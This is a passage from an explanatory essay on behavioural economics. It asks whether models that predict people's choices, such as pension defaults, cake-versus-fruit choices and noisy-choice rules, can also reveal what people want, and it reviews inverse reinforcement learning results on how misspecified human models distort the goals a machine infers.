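The 1,500 games were a random sample, so the result applies to the whole list, even though people have played fewer than one in 500 of the games on it. It does not apply to games outside the list. Independent repetitions would also be useful because Manning and Horton both have a financial interest in a company that makes software for such simulations. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) tested seven standard economic decision problems and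 found that a description of a language model's behaviour in one problem often failed in another with the same structure. If the simulated players are this sensitive to how a problem looks, their success in one family of games is little evidence that they would predict people's choices in auctions or about pensions.

### What separates the problems where models are complete?

Economic models succeed on some problems and fail on others, with no obvious pattern. Liang calls it "an interesting open question" whether the problems on which these models are complete "can be systematically differentiated" from the others. An answer would come very close to the rule that the behavioural sciences lack, because researchers could use it to estimate, from a description of a problem, how much of people's predictable behaviour a model is likely to miss.

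Economic models are still nearly complete for gambles with three outcomes, even though prospect theory is more restrictive there than with two. These results count against the discouraging possibility that models are complete only where they are so flexible that they could fit anything, as prospect theory nearly can with two-outcome gambles.

Another possibility is that the models work well only when people know the probabilities. Alexander Peysakhovich and Jeffrey Naecker found in 2017 that economic models did nearly as well as machine learning on three-outcome gambles with known probabilities, and much worse when the probabilities were unknown. Since both results come from the same study, the difference is less likely to be due to the participants or the methods. This explanation would also fit Savage's view that the theory belongs in small worlds. But it cannot be the whole answer, because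 the models also miss a good deal of what people do when they play a game for the first time, even though the players can see every payoff. The players do not know what the other player will choose, which may amount to the same difficulty as not knowing the probabilities.

What the researcher tries to predict may matter too. The models were nearly complete for the average rate of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not for the distribution of people's first moves in other games. An average hides differences between people, so it may be easier to predict. Nobody can yet separate these explanations, because different teams studied different problems, had different amounts of data and used different machine learning programs as the standard.

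Researchers could separate them by mapping the space of problems. They would list the features that might matter, such as the number of outcomes, whether people know the probabilities, whether another person is involved, whether people get feedback, and whether the prediction concerns an average or a distribution. They would then draw perhaps 200 problems at random from the combinations of these features and put each to the same number of people, with enough answers to estimate the lowest achievable error. They would use half of the problems to fit a rule that predicts a model's completeness from the features, and publish the rule's predictions for the other half before collecting the data for that half.

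The rule would have to predict completeness better than guessing the average for every problem. Economists should then test it on a kind of problem missing from the map, such as bargaining over a wage. If it predicted completeness there too, they would have found features that show where the model stops working, as Reynolds did for smooth flow. They could then use the predicted completeness and the predictable part of the error to estimate how much the model would miss in dollars, and compare that with what the user can tolerate. If the rule worked only inside the map, they would have to draw a new map for each kind of decision.

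## Is a model that predicts choices good enough to infer what people want?

Economists often fit a model to people's choices to learn what those people want. A government may use the result to decide which pension plan would suit workers best. Some computer scientists hope that machines will also learn their owners' wishes by watching them. Inferring what people want requires more of a model than predicting what they will choose. A model can predict a choice correctly while being wrong about its cause, but it can show what someone wants only if it is right about the cause too.

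### Pension defaults

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared employees who joined a company before and after it began automatically enrolling new staff in its 401(k), an American workplace pension that workers pay into from their salary. Far more of the later group took part. Many of them also kept the contribution rate and investment fund the company had picked, a combination few of the earlier group had chosen.

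An economist who knows whether a company enrols workers in its pension by default can predict many of their choices. Suppose 40 per cent of workers join when they have to sign up, and 85 per cent stay in when they have to opt out. It seems that 40 per cent want the pension, 15 per cent don't, and 45 per cent accept whichever default the company sets. Madrian and Shea attribute the pattern partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice. A worker in the 45 per cent may want to save but never get round to the form, may want whatever the company seems to recommend, or may not care. She makes the same choice in each case, but automatic enrolment gives her something she already wanted only in the first.

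The rational model can fit this behaviour too. Suppose the pension is worth V dollars to a worker, and changing the default takes effort that she values at c dollars. If she is not enrolled by default, she will sign up only if V is more than c. If she is enrolled by default, she will opt out only if V is less than −c. The default therefore affects her only if V lies between −c and c. If the form takes an hour and she values the hour at $30, V must lie between −$30 and $30. That is hard to believe of nearly half the staff if the employer adds $1,000 a year to the savings of everyone who joins. The economist could make the model fit by raising c to several thousand dollars. Her predictions would be as good as before, but she would conclude that workers strongly dislike filling in forms when they may only be putting it off.

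### Relying on choices that agree

One response is to learn only from choices that stay the same when the default changes. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe each decision as a set of options together with a frame. A frame is any feature, such as the default or the order of the options, that may affect the choice but that a planner treats as irrelevant to the person's welfare. On their rule, x is better for a person than y if, in every frame, she never chooses y when x is available.

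The rule cannot produce a circular ranking. Suppose it ranked x above y, y above z, and z above x. If she were offered all three, she would have to pick an option that she never picks when one of the other two is available, which is impossible. The rule also never ranks an available option above one she was willing to pick. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this property can rank more options.

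*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) cites an experiment in which students who had received a mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked whether they would sell it. Others, who were choosing between a mug and money, valued it at $3.12. If one person had both valuations, the rule would rank the mug above $3 and below $8, but it would not rank the mug against any amount between the two valuations, such as $5.

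The gap between the two valuations is a kind of error estimate. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the gap closes as people's inconsistencies shrink, so the standard theory is a limit of theirs, much as Galileo's law is a limit of the drag formula. To measure the gap, an economist has to observe choices in several frames, and a frame that nobody has tried might widen it.

*Behavioral Welfare Economics*, a later paper, defends this approach by arguing that it needs no unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying aims. But the rule often gives no answer. It cannot rank joining the pension against staying out for any of the 45 per cent, who are the only people the default affects.

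To get more answers, Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to discard some choices, such as those people make when they are confused or manipulated, if she can justify it. Sometimes no choice can provide the justification. Suppose a woman picks fruit for next week's lunch, but switches to cake when the time comes. The analyst could ask her in advance which choice to respect. But the woman would then be answering ahead of time, as she was when she picked the fruit, so her answer cannot show whether choices made in advance reflect what she wants better than choices made at lunch.

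### A rational agent inside the person

Infante and colleagues object to discarding choices in the hope of finding consistent preferences underneath. They call this "preference purification" and think it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

In one thought experiment, Joe picks whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but unlimited knowledge, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him, but he may still have no formula for weighing pleasure against health. If his reasoning doesn't settle the choice, he makes no mistake by following his inclination towards whatever is at the front. In that case, correcting Joe's reasoning would not reveal a settled preference.

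Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. When energy companies sell identical products under complicated tariffs, people often fail to buy from the cheapest. An economist can safely assume that they would rather pay less, because she can rank the companies by price regardless of how the buyer sees the options, but she has no such ranking for cake and fruit.

A doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient may have only the patient's answers to a survey about risky treatments. For this situation, Han Bleichrodt and two colleagues suggested fitting prospect theory to the answers, removing the probability weights and the extra weight on losses as if they were errors, and using the rest of the fitted model to choose the treatment. The imaginary people in the last section valued a 50 per cent chance of $20 at $7 and a 10 per cent chance at $3. If their probability weights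 are errors, the gambles are worth $10 and $2 to them. If the weights express how they feel about risk, $7 and $3 are correct. Prospect theory's completeness is 100 per cent on either reading, so it can't be used to decide between them.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends preference purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which is how well someone reasons, from structural rationality, which is whether her attitudes fit together. Beck argues that structural rationality can support purification without an inner agent. This answers the complaint about psychology, but there is often more than one way to make inconsistent attitudes fit together. Savage himself gave the inconsistent answers to Allais's questions. After picturing the gambles as numbered lottery tickets, he decided that his second answer was an error and reversed it, but reversing the first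 would have restored consistency equally well.

### Careless choices and hidden wishes

Computer scientists call the task of inferring goals from a series of decisions inverse reinforcement learning. They often allow for mistakes with a noisy-choice rule, which for two options is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)).

P is the probability of choosing the first option, Δ is how much more the chooser values the first option than the second, and β measures how consistently she picks the better one. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost never picks the worse option.

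Suppose Joe picks cake 73 per cent of the time. Then βΔ is about 1, which fits both β = 1 with Δ = 1 and β = 2 with Δ = 0.5. He may like cake much more than fruit and choose carelessly, or like it slightly more and choose carefully. Changing the price could show which is true. If he picks cake and fruit equally often when the fruit is $1 cheaper, the cake is worth $1 more to him. If he does so when the fruit is only 50 cents cheaper, the cake is worth 50 cents more and he is choosing more consistently. This works as long as the choice rule is right and β stays the same when the price changes.

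Now suppose the cake has been at the front all along, and being at the front adds 2 to the appeal of any food. If β is 1 and Joe values fruit by 1 more than cake, then cake has a net advantage of −1 + 2 = 1, and he picks it 73 per cent of the time. An analyst who ignores position will predict his choices perfectly but wrongly conclude that he values cake more. The price test would lead to the same error, because a $1 discount on fruit would exactly offset cake's net advantage.

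Swapping the foods would expose the problem, since Joe would then pick cake only about 5 per cent of the time. The analyst could then remove the effect of position and find that fruit is ahead by 1. But she would be assuming that this remainder is what Joe wants, and Infante and colleagues question that assumption. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would not rank the two foods, because Joe sometimes picks each. Taken literally, it gives no ranking even for someone who picks cake 99 times in 100 wherever it is placed.

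*Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations of how much such errors matter. A simulated person's irrationality sometimes made their goals easier to infer, provided the robot had the correct model of that irrationality. Wrongly assuming noisy choice did harm that was much larger than any difference between kinds of irrationality. In one example, a person who can see only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away, and the robot infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

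### Why watching for longer may not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation can separate a person's wishes from their mistakes without further assumptions. They describe a person by a goal R and a planner p, which turns the goal into behaviour, biases included. The behaviour π lists what the person would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. For any goal and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that goal, because a planner can ignore the goal and always produce π.

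If Joe always takes the cake, his behaviour fits at least three descriptions:

- He wants to do exactly what he does, and succeeds.
- He wants the opposite, and always picks the worst option for his goal.
- He wants nothing, and follows a fixed rule.

All of them predict the same actions in every possible situation, so observing more of Joe's actions cannot show which one is right. Someone who treats Joe as an agent only to predict what he will do can use whichever is most convenient. But a machine that acts on his behalf has to pick one, and depending on which it picks, it might bring him cake, fruit or nothing.

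When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any goal and planner that fit Joe together generate his behaviour, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Each of the odd descriptions above adds only a few lines to that program, so they are among the simplest available. Reversing both the goal and the planner in a sensible account of Joe also adds very little, so that account is about as simple as one in which he wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

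These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which any chosen description is short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is considerably longer than the odd ones. One of their reasons is that it must give the exact size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The reversal result is a problem even if the conjecture is false.

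The theorem shows that to infer what Joe wants, the analyst needs an assumption that she did not get from his behaviour, such as that people usually choose well when a decision is easy and familiar. It does not rule out knowing what he wants. Asking Joe does not remove the need for an assumption, because his answer is more behaviour, and she has to assume that he is normally truthful. Evidence about how he reaches his decisions might help more, because a list of his actions does not include it. The code of the Connect 4 robot, for example, shows that it searches for the best move rather than the worst. Someone with similar knowledge of Joe's brain could rule out some planners, though she would still have to decide which part of the process counted as his goal.

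### Which errors are harmless

An analyst who assumes a planner, a rule that turns goals into behaviour, needs to know how wrong it can be without misleading her about the person's goal. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the rule she assumes f and the rule the person actually follows g. The person's true goal R* produces the behaviour g(R*), and the analyst looks for a goal R that would produce the same behaviour under her rule, so that f(R) = g(R*). The error is harmless if every such R is equivalent to R* for her purpose.

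They prove that, if the assumed rule would recover the goal well enough when correct, an incorrect one is harmless exactly when

g = f ∘ t,

where t changes a goal only into an equivalent one. In other words, the person must act as though she had changed her goal in some way that doesn't matter and then followed the assumed rule.

A mistake about β passes this test. If Joe's β is 2 and the analyst assumes it is 1, she infers differences in value that are twice as large as the real ones, but she still ranks everything correctly. Ignoring position fails the test, because the 2 added to whatever is at the front can make Joe seem to prefer cake when he prefers fruit.

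Whether the model is good enough also depends on when two sets of preferences count as equivalent. Suppose Joe values cake over fruit by 1 and tea over coffee by 0.5, but chooses drinks more carefully, with a β of 4 for drinks and 1 for food. An analyst who assumes a β of 1 for both will infer that he values cake over fruit by 1 and tea over coffee by 2. She will still give him cake and tea, which is the best combination. But if the only options are cake with coffee and fruit with tea, she will choose fruit with tea, although Joe would prefer cake with coffee. Skalse and Abate distinguish between goals that share the same best course of action and goals that give the same ranking of all courses of action.

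They prove that two goals rank everything alike in a given environment only if they differ by a combination of three changes. The first multiplies all the rewards by a positive number. The second gives a reward early and takes it back later, for example by adding a point when Joe enters a shop and subtracting it when he leaves. The third moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average reward. This third change allows any reward for results that never happen. A goal inferred in a town without trams could therefore place any value on a tram ride, even if it correctly ranks everything people can do there. McFadden's railway forecast avoided this problem because he assumed that commuters would judge the new trains by features they already weighed in other journeys.

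### When a small error stays small

Every rule for human choice will be somewhat wrong, so an analyst also needs to know how quickly the error in the inferred goal grows as the rule becomes less accurate. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) analyses this for a wide class of rules, including cases where the observed behaviour differs slightly from what the rule predicts or the analyst has a parameter wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) found that one can construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred goal. They also found assumptions under which the error in the goal is at most proportional to the error in the rule, and supported their analysis with simulated and human data.

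The noisy-choice rule shows how both can happen. Solving it for the difference in value gives Δ = ln(P/(1 − P))/β. With β = 1, the results are:

| How often Joe picks cake | Inferred advantage of cake |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 73% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 |

A caterer ordering cakes can ignore the difference between 99.9 and 99.99 per cent, but that difference changes the inferred advantage by 2.3, more than a change from 50 to 90 per cent does. If habit makes Joe choose slightly more consistently than the rule implies, an analyst could greatly overestimate how much he would mind losing his cake.

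If all the probabilities lie between 10 and 90 per cent, the damage is limited. An error of e in the probability then changes the inferred advantage by at most

e/(0.09β).

With β = 1, an error of one percentage point changes the advantage by no more than 0.11. This seems similar to the range of validity for a simple model of a falling body, and an analyst can easily check whether the probabilities she observes are in the right range.

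It is hard to measure e, the gap between how often Joe picks cake and how often he would pick it if he followed the rule with his true goal. When the cake was at the front and Joe really preferred fruit, he picked cake 73 per cent of the time. He would have picked it 27 per cent of the time if he had followed the rule with his true goal, so e was 46 percentage points. The analyst saw no error because she had chosen the goal that fitted his behaviour. Measures of predictive success, including completeness, record the gap that remains after fitting, so a model can score perfectly even when e is large.

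### Testing a model on known wishes

To measure e, researchers need people whose goals they already know. In Vernon Smith's auctions, the card he gave each buyer fixed what a unit was worth to that buyer. An analyst who saw only the bids could infer the values on the cards and publish her results before checking them against the cards. Researchers could repeat this with different defaults, time limits and arrangements of the options. If her rankings stayed correct throughout, the errors in her rule would be harmless for that kind of task. Energy tariffs allow a similar test outside the laboratory, as long as everyone wants the lower price.

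Success with assigned goals would not prove that the rule works for people's own goals. People may pursue a number on a card more calmly than they resist a cake, and SuperReasoner has no assigned goal for an analyst to recover. For pensions, an employer could randomly assign new workers to automatic enrolment, voluntary sign-up, or a form that requires a choice. Analysts would use the first year's data to infer how many in each group want to save, and publish the figures. The employer would then explain the plan to everyone and ask them to choose again with a single click and no default.

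If the groups now chose alike, and in the proportions that one of the models had inferred, that model's estimate would reflect something more stable than a reaction to the form. If they still differed according to their original default, the default may have shaped what people wanted, or people may have stuck with it out of inertia despite the explanation. Adding a group that got the explanation on its first day would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

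Even a clear result would not test the assumption that an informed choice without a default is the one to respect. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that people share assumptions of this kind. Researchers could measure how far this agreement extends by asking the workers, and people outside the company, which of the original choices were mistakes. They would probably find wide agreement about paying more for identical electricity and much less about cake. If the workers disagreed about the pension, the employer could not work out which default to set just by predicting more accurately who would enrol.
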